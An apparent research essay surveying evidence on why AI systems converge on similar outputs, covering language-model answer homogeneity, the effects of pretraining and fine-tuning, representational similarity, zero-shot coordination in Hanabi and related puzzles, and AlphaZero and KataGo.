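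$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}.$$

$N$ is 1 if switching models changes an answer no more than asking the same model again, and 0 if two models' answers to the same prompt are as far apart as random pairs of answers.

With embeddings, the three distances were 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs, so $N$ is 0.905. Answers from different models are 74% farther apart than answers from the same model, but $N$ suggests near-total agreement because the random pairs, most of which answer different prompts, are so far apart. If $D_{\text{random}}$ were about 0.29, the typical distance between Schaeffer and colleagues' different-idea pairs, $N$ would fall to about 0.60. This is only an illustration, because the two studies used different embedding models. Qiu and colleagues advise using $N$ only to rank the measures.

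The ranking is still informative. $N$ was 0.805 for matching the content of individual sentences but 0.341 for BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words. It was lowest for the stock phrases that open and close an answer, at 0.115 and 0.101. Models from different companies tend to express similar ideas in their own phrasing, which helps explain how Suzuki and colleagues' classifier could tell public models apart so well by their text.

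The evidence on whether models are becoming more alike is mixed. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, used embeddings to compare 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When they asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 questions from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Qiu and colleagues found that embedding distances in five families of open-weight models fell by 10% between 2024 and 2026, but the distance in sentence content rose by 9.6%. Parikh found no general trend across releases after separating small models from large ones.

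### Four possible causes

Shared text is only one possible explanation for this agreement. The models could also have learned from one another's outputs, their developers could have used similar training after pretraining, or the prompts could allow less variety than they seem to.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 kinds instead of 4, but 44% of the answers were "durian" and 34% were "rambutan". Removing the instruction to reply with one word left "oak" at 95% of answers. Changing the prompt can therefore change which answer is most common, but this does not explain why models from different companies converge on the same answers, or why people's answers to a similar question vary more.

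Training on other models' outputs is harder to assess because companies rarely publish their data. Jiang and colleagues name it as a possible cause, and Patel and colleagues say they cannot rule it out. Parikh found one possible sign of it in the open OLMo models, whose developers publish their data. The pretrained OLMo 3.1 model with 32 billion weights never produced "serendipity" in 199 valid attempts to pick a word, but after fine-tuning on example conversations, it produced the word 14% of the time. Those examples included a simulated tool for generating random words, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word, though only 21 times in 2.15 million examples. Parikh presents the link as a correlation.

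After pretraining, a model usually goes through several more stages of training. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains it to predict example answers. Preference optimization then makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that raters preferred, and some developers add RLVR. The table shows how often three open models gave the most common answer in Parikh's census after each stage.

| Model | Pretraining only | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning |
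|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Supervised fine-tuning, which is still a form of imitation, produces the largest change. Some of that change only reflects the model learning to answer questions at all. Later stages can also matter, depending on the measure. Qiu and colleagues found that preference optimization reduced the embedding distance between OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from 0.252 to 0.172, and RLVR then reduced it only slightly more, to 0.164. Both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, so their similar training may have made them more alike.

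Later training can also make a model less conventional. DeepSeek built v3-0324 and v3.2 from the same pretrained model, but their most common answers differ in 40 of Parikh's 96 categories. The later model, v3.2, had continued training and a new reinforcement-learning recipe, and it is the third most unusual of the 105 models. Much of the difference disappears when each model always gives its most probable word, so the new training mainly widened the range of answers v3.2 samples.

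### Tracing the agreement back to pretraining

If shared text causes the agreement, the agreement should already appear in base models, which have had only pretraining. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*. They first fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors that taught it the format "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 used the five test topics or the images the researchers expected for them. The fine-tuned model still favored one image for four of the five topics, such as a river for time.

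Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor for each test topic to the fine-tuning data and trained again. If the image was already the one the model used most, its share rose to 48–92%, depending on the topic. If it had ranked sixth, it reached only 1–12%. The model did not adopt food images, which it had never used for these topics. After training on a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, it still compared time to a river in 48% of cases. They conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify a preference but not introduce one.

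That conclusion is too strong for larger amounts of data. In their own follow-up, five to seven copies of the same example were enough to teach the implausible image, and commercial fine-tuning sets are far larger than theirs. "Serendipity" may be another exception, although zero occurrences in 199 attempts are compatible with a base probability of up to about 1.5%.

Fortier and colleagues also tested three base models. Their answers varied when they were simply asked to complete a metaphor, but adding the opening "Sure! Happy to help" made them much more repetitive. With this opening, all three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. For time, however, Llama used a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 used a thief in 85% and 76%. For nostalgia, each model had a different most common answer. Pretraining therefore left these models with some shared tendencies,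 but it does not by itself explain why finished models so consistently compare time to a river, unless another wording would lead all three base models to do the same.

Parikh also found, across many more subjects, that base models often already favor the answer most common among the 105 models. He gave base models about six popular answers in each category and checked which one they assigned the highest probability. That answer matched the most common one among the 105 models in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and supervised fine-tuning did not raise this share. Parikh reads this as support for Fortier and colleagues, and for *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, which found that fine-tuning on random-choice tasks settles a model on a distribution already present in the base model.

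Fine-tuning can turn a modest shared preference into near-unanimity. Suppose two base models both answer "river" 55% of the time and "thief" 45%. Their answers match 50.5% of the time. If fine-tuning raises each model's more likely answer to 95%, they match 90.5% of the time. If the second model had started with the opposite preference, the same fine-tuning would reduce their match rate from 49.5% to 9.5%. As in *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics*, the models converge only if they start with the same preference, and a shared corpus is one reason they might.

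Shared text thus plausibly explains much of which answers models have in common, and later training explains much of why they give those answers more often than people do. This only partly supports the argument. Fortier and colleagues did not examine the pretraining data, and recent web text includes the output of earlier chatbots, so even a base model may have learned some of its preferences from them. A cleaner test would compare base models trained on corpora that do not overlap.

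### Similarity inside the networks

Networks may also come to represent their inputs in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some are trained on images and others on text. If so, networks could become alike without sharing any text, because their data describe the same world, and a system trained on reward in that world might converge too.

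*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two purely statistical reasons why larger networks can look more alike. First, many measures that compare the overall geometry of two sets of representations give unrelated networks higher similarity scores as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of test inputs. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favors deeper networks because they have more pairs of layers to compare.

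To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues randomly shuffle which input goes with which representation in one network. This removes any real relationship, so the scores after many shuffles show how much similarity arises by chance. They then rescale the original score so that any score within the range expected by chance counts as zero. When a study reports the best match between layers, they also search for the best match in every shuffle.

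After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which inputs are close to one another. The measure of this agreement lists the $k$ nearest neighbors of each input in both networks and counts how many they share. For unrelated networks and $n$ inputs, the expected share is $k/(n-1)$, so with 10 neighbors and 1,001 inputs it is 1%, however wide the networks are. Image and text networks still shared significantly more neighbors than chance, although the distances to those neighbors did not match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that still showed convergence differ from the others in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret.

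Even the agreement about neighbors may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues found in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that it drops sharply on larger sets of images and captions unless $k$ grows in proportion, and that stronger language models do not produce a finer match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of this drop to the larger number of inputs, which brings the nearest neighbors closer and makes the test stricter.

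Architecture is another possible source of similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained weights scored 0.864 on a common measure of overall geometry, while trained models scored 0.612. Gröger and colleagues found that network width inflates this measure, so some of the 0.864 may be chance similarity. Still, the result shows that models can score high without having learned the same things.

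There is much less evidence about networks that learn to act. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as largely unexplored for models that predict the consequences of actions. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained networks on a navigation task with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. DQN learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring, while PPO directly adjusts the probability of each action. The two performed comparably but differed in which situations they learned to treat as equivalent. On the three-by-three board, for example, DQN would tend to group cells that are mirror images across the diagonal, which are equally far from the goal, while PPO would tend to group cells that call for the same move.

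The same difference appeared in other tasks and affected how well the networks' learning transferred to new ones. So networks that earned the same reward still represented the task differently. But the difference depended consistently on the algorithm, so developers who used the same algorithm might still end up with similar networks.

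## Hanabi players trained apart, and language models set the same kind of puzzle

On the three-by-three board, two walkers who train apart and then have to cross by the same route match only one time in six. Researchers have measured the same effect in cooperative games, where agents from separate training runs must work together without first practicing together or agreeing on a plan. This problem, called zero-shot coordination, offers the clearest examples of many policies earning the same top reward, because each agent does very well with its training partner and fails only when paired with an agent from another run.

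### Nine good levers and a slightly worse one

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) starts with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they receive nothing. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

In self-play training, an agent learns by playing with a copy of itself. It settles on one of the nine levers worth 1.0, but the reward does not favor any one of them. Two agents from separate runs therefore pull the same lever only one time in nine and score about 0.11 points on average. They would always score 0.9 if both pulled the 0.9 lever, but self-play never leads to that choice because an agent and its copy can score 1.0 together.

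The 1.0 levers are symmetric: swapping any two leaves the game unchanged, so the payoffs give two strangers no shared reason to prefer one of them. The 0.9 lever is unique, so both strangers can single it out. It would remain the better choice at any payoff above 1/9.

Hu and colleagues build this reasoning into the training objective. Let $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$ be the expected reward when the two players follow policies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$. Self-play maximizes $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$ itself. Other-Play, their method, instead maximizes

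$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of all relabelings that leave the game unchanged and $\phi$ is one of them, drawn at random. An agent that always pulls the third lever now trains with a partner who is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so it earns 0.11. An agent that pulls the odd lever earns 0.9, because no relabeling moves that lever. The old objective had nine equally good deterministic solutions, and the new one has a single best solution. Across 30 seeds, the Other-Play agents earned 0.9 with their training partners and with strangers, while the self-play agents earned 1.0 with their training partners and failed to coordinate with anyone else.

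This agreement requires no human data, but it does require designers to share a training method. Hu and colleagues ask which learning rule independent designers should agree on before they build agents that will have to work together. The shared method then produces the kind of agreement that shared text may produce among language models.

### Why a hint in Hanabi can carry any meaning

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. The cards come in five colors and are numbered from 1 to 5. The team builds one stack per color in ascending order and scores a point for each card it places, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight tokens to give a hint. A hint identifies every card of a chosen color or number in one partner's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. Three misplayed cards end the game,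 and under the official rules the team then scores zero.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calculates that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to reveal both the color and the number of all 25 cards it wants to play. Good teams therefore use hints to convey more than their literal meaning. If a partner points to one red card when more useful hints are available, the card's owner can infer that it is probably playable without knowing its number.

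Players infer some of these extra meanings by considering why a partner chose a hint. In a move called the finesse, one player gives a hint that will tempt a second player to play a red 2 before the red 1 is on the table. A third player sees the coming mistake and concludes that the hint makes sense only if they hold the red 1. They play it first, so the one hint gets both cards played.

Other meanings are arbitrary conventions. A pair could decide that "red" means "play your second card" and "blue" means "discard your first". Relabeling the colors leaves the game unchanged. If each of the five color hints has a different agreed meaning, there are therefore $5! = 120$ versions of the code with the same expected score, and the reward doesn't determine which one a pair learns.

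People rely heavily on such meanings. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculated how likely each card that people played was to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. In two-player games on a public website, plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. People's plays failed 5.3% of the time, compared with 15.6% for a player who always chose the card that was safest on the literal information. The website's community publishes a written system of conventions, so these players had a shared text to learn from, and Fukushima and colleagues expect casual players to rely on conventions less.

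### Twenty-four points with a partner, two and a half with a stranger

Hu and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest reinforcement-learning method for the game. They also tried SAD plus Other-Play, SAD plus an extra task in which the network predicts whether a card is playable, and SAD plus both. For each of the four methods, they trained twelve agents and had every agent play with every other.

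| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods have nearly equal scores in self-play, but in cross-play the plain SAD agents lose nearly all of their score. One of them hinted a particular color to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

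To apply Other-Play, Hu and colleagues shuffled the colors separately for each player in every training game. A card that one agent sees as red may look blue to its partner, so a code that depends on particular colors fails during training, but agents can still learn one that treats all colors alike. One Other-Play agent used every color hint to mean "play your fifth card", and it was the worst partner for the best Other-Play agent. Leaving out the least compatible of the twelve agents raises the cross-play score for SAD with Other-Play from 15.32 to 18.28.

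The 2.52 overstates the effect of the seed alone, because each set of twelve agents combined four network designs with three seeds. For a test with people, Hu and colleagues chose an existing self-play agent that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed. They picked it for its cross-play scores, so it may be more compatible than most. The card-prediction task raised cross-play scores by 15 points while barely changing self-play scores, so a training detail can strongly affect which of the equally good policies a run reaches.

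Agents that agree with one another were also better partners for people in this test. Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with the chosen self-play agent and one with the best Other-Play agent, which had also learned card prediction. They averaged 9.15 points with the self-play agent and 15.75 with the Other-Play agent. Players kept their points if they ran out of lives, which happened in 85% of games with the self-play agent and 45% with the Other-Play agent.

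In an earlier comparison, Bard and colleagues ran an algorithm called ACHA 50 times on the two-player game, and the runs diverged in two ways. About a third stayed below 15 points and seemed to have stopped improving, which fits the LessWrong commenter's point that reinforcement learning gets stuck in local maxima. Among the successful runs, agents with similar scores had learned different codes. The ten best agents scored 20 or more when playing with copies of themselves but much less with one another, and some scored almost nothing with any other agent.

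Although Hanabi allows many solutions, their second algorithm, Rainbow, produced nearly identical strategies in every run. Its agents mostly hinted numbers, usually to signal that the partner's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suggest two reasons. Rainbow could remember only one past action, which ruled out most codes, and early failures probably pushed its estimates of each action's value toward zero, so all runs started learning from about the same point.

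### Building the same conventions twice

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries and removes only the conventions that break them. It cannot determine whether a color hint or a number hint should mean "play this card", because colors and numbers have different roles in the game. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) removes arbitrary conventions in another way.

Their agent interprets every past action as if its partner had chosen it at random, but assumes that both players will act well from now on. When its partner gives a red hint, the agent therefore infers only that the card is red, so secret codes cannot form. It still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to make good use of the literal facts.

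With these assumptions, the policy is unique in a game where players take turns. The rules and the literal information determine the value of every action at the last move, and so determine the policy there. That policy determines the values at the move before, and so on back to the start. The policy is unique even when actions tie, because the theoretical version of the method chooses each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q/T)$, where $Q$ is the action's value and $T$ is a constant called the temperature. Two equally good actions therefore get equal probabilities, whereas in ordinary training the policy may come to favor either one by chance.

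The method then brings conventions back in stages. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as if a level-1 agent had chosen them. Level-1 agents tend to point out useful cards, so a level-2 agent treats a hint about a card as evidence that the card is worth playing. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way. Each level determines the next, so separate runs should arrive at the same conventions, although training noise can add up over the levels.

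Fukushima and colleagues applied their calculation to the released agents and confirmed that meaning builds up in this way. At the first level, plays failed only 1.6 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted. At the fifth level, the difference was 21.7 points, not far below the figure for pairs of people.

The three-player game gives the cleanest comparison between runs because the ten agents for each method differ only in their seed. Each cross-play team combines agents from three runs. The last column gives scores with Clone Bot, a network trained to imitate human players using 113,900 online games.

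| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 22.71 | 22.50 | 14.09 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 23.38 | 23.02 | 13.88 |

Other-Play agents lose 6.6 points when paired with agents they didn't train with, while level-4 agents lose about 0.4. Level-1 agents agree almost perfectly, but they score about three points less than level-4 agents because they have no conventions.

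These agents learned from reward without any human games, and they still became alike. Convergence therefore does not require shared text, and an objective with only one solution can be enough. The agents did not become especially humanlike, though. Level-4 agents score 23.02 with one another but 13.88 with Clone Bot, which imitates human players. Part of that difference is due to Clone Bot's weakness, as it scores only 17.46 with copies of itself.

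The uniqueness result does not cover games in which players act at the same time, such as the lever game. Hu and colleagues suggest treating one player as moving first and hiding that move from the second. In the lever game, the second player would then assume that the first pulled a lever at random, so any 1.0 lever would be a best reply. At a low temperature, the player would pick among the nine with equal probability. The first player would do the same. Every run would reach the same policy, but the players would match only one time in nine. Two agents can thus follow identical policies and fail to coordinate, which matters for interpreting the results from language models.

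### Cat and Dog

*Off-Belief Learning* also introduced a smaller puzzle, Cat and Dog, that isolates the choice between a convention and a safe alternative. Alice sees a cat or a dog that a wall hides from Bob, and Bob has to work out which it is. Alice can switch on a light that Bob sees, leave it off, remove the wall and lose 5 points, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can then guess, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or stop and gain 0.5 points. They share all gains and losses.

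Partners who have agreed on a code score 10 every time, and "on means cat" works as well as "on means dog". Without an agreed code, Alice should remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal and guess correctly. They then score $10 - 5 = 5$, because removing the wall deducts 5 points. If Alice signals instead, and they share a code with probability $p$, they expect $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$ points, which is more than 5 only if $p$ exceeds 75%. Agents from ten self-play runs scored 10 with about half of the others and −10 with the rest. Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning removed the wall at the method's first level.

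Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave this puzzle and eight others to language models. The models did not train on the games but received a description of the rules, an explanation of cross-play and an instruction to aim for a high cross-play score. If pretraining had taught them a common convention, they could have used it here.

In Cat and Dog, pairs of models from different companies scored well below the safe 5 points. Hayler and colleagues describe one failed game with Gemini 3 Pro as Alice and GPT-5.2 as Bob. Gemini wrote that neither code was inherently better, but chose "on" for the cat because an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 called "light on = dog" the natural convention and guessed accordingly. Gemini used its own code consistently, so it coordinated well when paired with itself.

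Some failures came from uninformative signals rather than opposite conventions. When asked 100 times from the same starting point, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched the light on no matter which animal they saw, so Bob could not tell which it was. The three models come from different companies but made the same mistake.

Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, used the safe policy. As Alice they nearly always removed the wall, and as Bob they took the 0.5 points when the signal was ambiguous. Their choices got much worse when Hayler and colleagues switched off their step-by-step reasoning. Their choices also changed when they were told in the prompt that their partner was an identical copy. Both models then removed the wall only about half the time when they saw a dog, and GPT-5.2's rate fell from about 75% to 5%. The models acted as if a copy would find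 the same code natural, but their answers were not consistent enough for that to work.

Newer models still give mixed results. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 74% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting and in none at its lowest. Grok 4.5 removed it in 49% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 11%.

### Programs written for both players

Hayler and colleagues also had five models write programs that play both roles. For self-play, they ran each program's Alice with its own Bob. For cross-play, they paired programs that the same model had written on separate occasions, and programs from different models. The two Tiny Hanabi games in the table resemble Cat and Dog. The first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can either signal which one by choosing action A or C, or choose a safe action.

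| Game | Self-play | Same model, separate programs | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Tiny Hanabi, two equally good codes | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Tiny Hanabi, one best code | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |

In Cat and Dog, almost every program scored close to perfectly when paired with itself. Pairs of programs written by different models scored zero or less in 51% of games, about what they would get by choosing codes with a coin toss. Pairs written by the same model did so in 37% of games. Both rates are too high for signaling to beat the safe choice. The figures for individual models are very noisy because each rests on only three pairs of programs. GPT-5.2's programs mostly agreed with each other, as did Gemini 3 Pro's, while Claude Opus 4.5's averaged −7.50 when paired with each other.

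Many programs tried to derive a code from the order of the words, but they used different orders. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so turning the light on meant a cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so leaving it off meant a cat. Hayler and colleagues add that translating the game can reverse the order, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes alphabetically before *Katze* (cat).

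The same habit succeeds in the second row. This version of Tiny Hanabi also has two equally good codes, worth 10 points, and a safe choice worth 8. The reward doesn't favor either code, but nearly all programs matched A with 1 and C with 2, following a convention common in human writing, and strangers averaged 9.53. Agents that reason only from the structure of the game would have to settle for 8.

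In the third row, the payoffs favor one code, which matches A with 2 and C with 1. Because the reward has a single optimum, agents that maximize it should agree. Some programs still followed alphabetical order, and scores between models dropped to 6.48. A habit learned from text can therefore help models agree when the reward allows several solutions, but it can also prevent agreement when there is only one.

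Models that play move by move did better in a game that depends on meaning. In Hint-Guess, one player shows a card from their own hand to point a partner to a target card, for example one that shares the target's color or symbol. These models matched people's scores from earlier research and used the same strategies, although they occasionally failed in ways that people probably would not. The code-writing models did poorly because they fell back on sorting the cards or counting their positions.

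In Cat and Dog, Hayler and colleagues told the models to avoid any convention that an equivalent one could replace. This short instruction solved the problem for the models playing move by move, which then removed the wall consistently. Like Other-Play, it works because everyone adopts the same rule in advance. But it lowered scores in a ten-round version, where partners can settle on a code as they play. GPT-5.2's average fell from 83 points to 50, and Grok 4.1 Fast's from 96 to 50, because both took the safe choice in every round.

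### What the failures say about shared text

Shared text did not give these models a common code for Cat and Dog. This is weaker evidence against the shared-text explanation than it seems, because Hayler and colleagues did not test people on Cat and Dog. If people were evenly split over what the light means, models that imitated them perfectly would also disagree half the time. Hint-Guess and the alphabetical code suggest that models coordinate when human habits clearly favor one answer.

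The study also cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. These models had been through reinforcement learning, which may have changed which convention each one preferred, or how strongly. Reinforcement learning may also have taught the two smaller models the reasoning that led them to the safe choice. Testing one open model on the puzzle after each stage of its training would help separate these effects.

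The Hanabi results support the argument's claim about reward more directly, because the agents learned only from reward. But systems trained on outcomes would probably diverge less on other tasks than they do in cooperative games with little communication. These games reward agents for inventing codes, and researchers chose them because many codes work equally well. An agent working alone to prove theorems or fix software gains nothing from a private code.

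Cross-play also magnifies small differences. A difference only in what the light means can turn two Cat and Dog policies' 10 points into −10. A cross-play score of 2.52 in Hanabi therefore shows that the agents cannot work together, but not how much of their play differs.

In games between two opponents, scores can have the opposite problem and fail to show differences in play. MacQueen and Wright (2023) explain why in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*. In a coordination game, an optimal strategy learned in self-play has no guaranteed result with a new partner, because a player who learned to choose one action earns nothing with a partner who learned to choose the other. But when one player's gain is always the other's loss, such a strategy keeps its guaranteed result against any opponent. Two Go programs could therefore play quite differently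 and both do well against strangers, so we have to compare their moves to find out whether they have converged.

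## Chess and Go programs trained without human games

Some of the strongest chess and Go programs learned only from winning and losing against themselves. They never saw a human game, so shared human data cannot explain what they have in common with one another or with people. Arbitrary codes like those that separate Hanabi agents also have no use in these games, because the players are opponents.

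### How AlphaZero learns

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes the method. A neural network takes a position and produces a probability $p(a)$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of the game's result. Monte Carlo tree search then explores possible continuations, favoring moves that have a high probability under the network or have led to promising positions. AlphaZero converts the number of times the search tried each move into a second, usually better set of move probabilities, $\pi(a)$. It uses $\pi$ to choose moves for both sides until the game ends with a result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

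Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) + c\|\theta\|^2.$$

The first term moves the estimate $v$ toward the actual result, the second moves the network's probabilities toward those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network improves the search, which then produces better games to learn from.

The second term is the same cross-entropy that language models minimize. Language models trained on one corpus share a target, whereas each AlphaZero run creates its target from its own games. Two runs can therefore both reach a low loss while preferring different moves.

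Two very strong AlphaZero runs should differ less in their estimates of who is winning than in the moves they choose. When one player's gain is the other's loss, every position has a single value under perfect play, even if several moves achieve it. AlphaZero estimates the results of its own play, which is not perfect, but the two runs' estimates should still be close.

### Four replies to the Ruy Lopez

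McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, compared training runs that started from different random seeds. One comparison uses the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White's third move attacks a black knight with a bishop (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5). Black can challenge the bishop with a pawn (3...a6) or bring out the other knight (3...Nf6, the Berlin Defense) or a bishop (3...Bc5). The table gives the probability that each run's network assigned to these replies, without search, after a million training steps.

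| Reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3...a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| 3...Nf6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| 3...Bc5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

If each run chose its reply at random according to these probabilities, two runs with the same favorite would play the same reply about 80% of the time, and two with different favorites about 9% of the time. McGrath and colleagues, who include the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, do not find the split surprising because they see no major theoretical difference between the two main replies. Human players long considered the Berlin Defense slightly worse, until Kramnik made it popular at the top level.

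The training method may explain why each run commits so strongly to one of two nearly equal moves. The search tries a move more often if the network already gives it a higher probability, and the network is then trained to match the search, so a small early preference can grow. *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* describes the same kind of self-reinforcement. McGrath and colleagues did not test this explanation, and four runs are too few to estimate how often training would settle on each reply.

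All four runs gave low probabilities to the same moves, with about 1% for 3...Bc5 and about 5% for all the remaining legal moves combined. As on the three-by-three board, runs converge on a choice that is clearly better than the others, but can differ when several choices are equally good.

However, training runs do not always settle on different moves when several are equally good. White has 20 possible first moves, and an untrained network gives them nearly equal probabilities, for an entropy of about $\log_2 20 = 4.32$ bits. After training, the entropy was 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in three runs, about the same as an even choice among seven or eight moves, so each run still used several first moves. Part of this variety arises because AlphaZero adds random noise and samples its early moves in training games to keep exploring.

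The similar entropies are only weak evidence of agreement, because entropy measures how widely a run spreads its choices, not which moves it chooses. Two runs could have identical entropies and opposite favorites, as runs 1 and 2 nearly do in the Ruy Lopez.

### Rediscovering what people know

AlphaZero also came to resemble human players. Silver and colleagues listed the 12 most common human openings, each appearing more than 100,000 times in an online database. AlphaZero discovered all 12 and played them frequently during training, though it may not have still preferred all of them at the end. McGrath and colleagues found that it briefly adopted 2.d4 after 1.e4 e5, then dropped it in favor of 2.Nf3, the standard human choice.

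In Go, too, AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered standard corner openings that human players study, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games. The program favored different openings at different stages of training and also found strategies outside traditional human theory.

McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for human concepts inside the chess network. A probe is a simple formula fitted to predict a fact about a position from the network's internal activity, and each of theirs could use only a small part of that activity. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with handwritten scoring rules for things like king safety and piece mobility. The researchers added 116 narrower concepts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. A probe of the activity halfway through the 20-layer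 network could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score.

They repeated the analysis on a second training run, and the concepts developed in a very consistent way. In both cases the probes looked for concepts that people had already named, so they could not detect new concepts, whether shared by both runs or unique to one. A successful probe shows only that information about a concept is present. The network may not use that information, or may represent something else that correlates with the concept. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard or impossible to recover.

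McGrath and colleagues also examined more directly how AlphaZero evaluates a position, by predicting its estimate $v$ from the difference between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. In the best-fitting formula, the weight of each piece settled near its conventional value, which is about three pawns for a knight and nine for a queen. AlphaZero and people thus value the pieces similarly, although neither learned these values from the other.

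Human players and AlphaZero also reached this knowledge in different ways. In recorded games from before 1800, White nearly always began with 1.e4, and the entropy of the first move was only 0.33 bits. As players took up other openings, it rose to 1.87 bits by the end of the twentieth century. AlphaZero started with every first move and narrowed its choices. Since the data and the learning process both differed, the game itself is the most likely reason that people and the program value many of the same things.

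A shared task can therefore cause some of the convergence that the argument attributes to shared text. If some moves in a game are better than others, programs that learn to win will find them. This differs from instrumental convergence, because every run had the same final goal. It is compatible with the argument's third step, since the reward still leaves ties such as the one in the Ruy Lopez, but how much the reward leaves open depends heavily on the task.

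### One mistake in several Go programs

The argument predicts the most freedom in situations that training never covered, and a weakness in Go programs provides some evidence about such situations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, whereas the adversary trained against fixed copies of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training.

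The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo's search used 4,096 visits (steps of the search) per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The adversary plays at about the level of a novice, and amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges one kind of position, in which a large group of KataGo's stones forms a ring that the opponent can surround and capture. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before it loses the ring. Wang and colleagues say that a person would easily see the danger.

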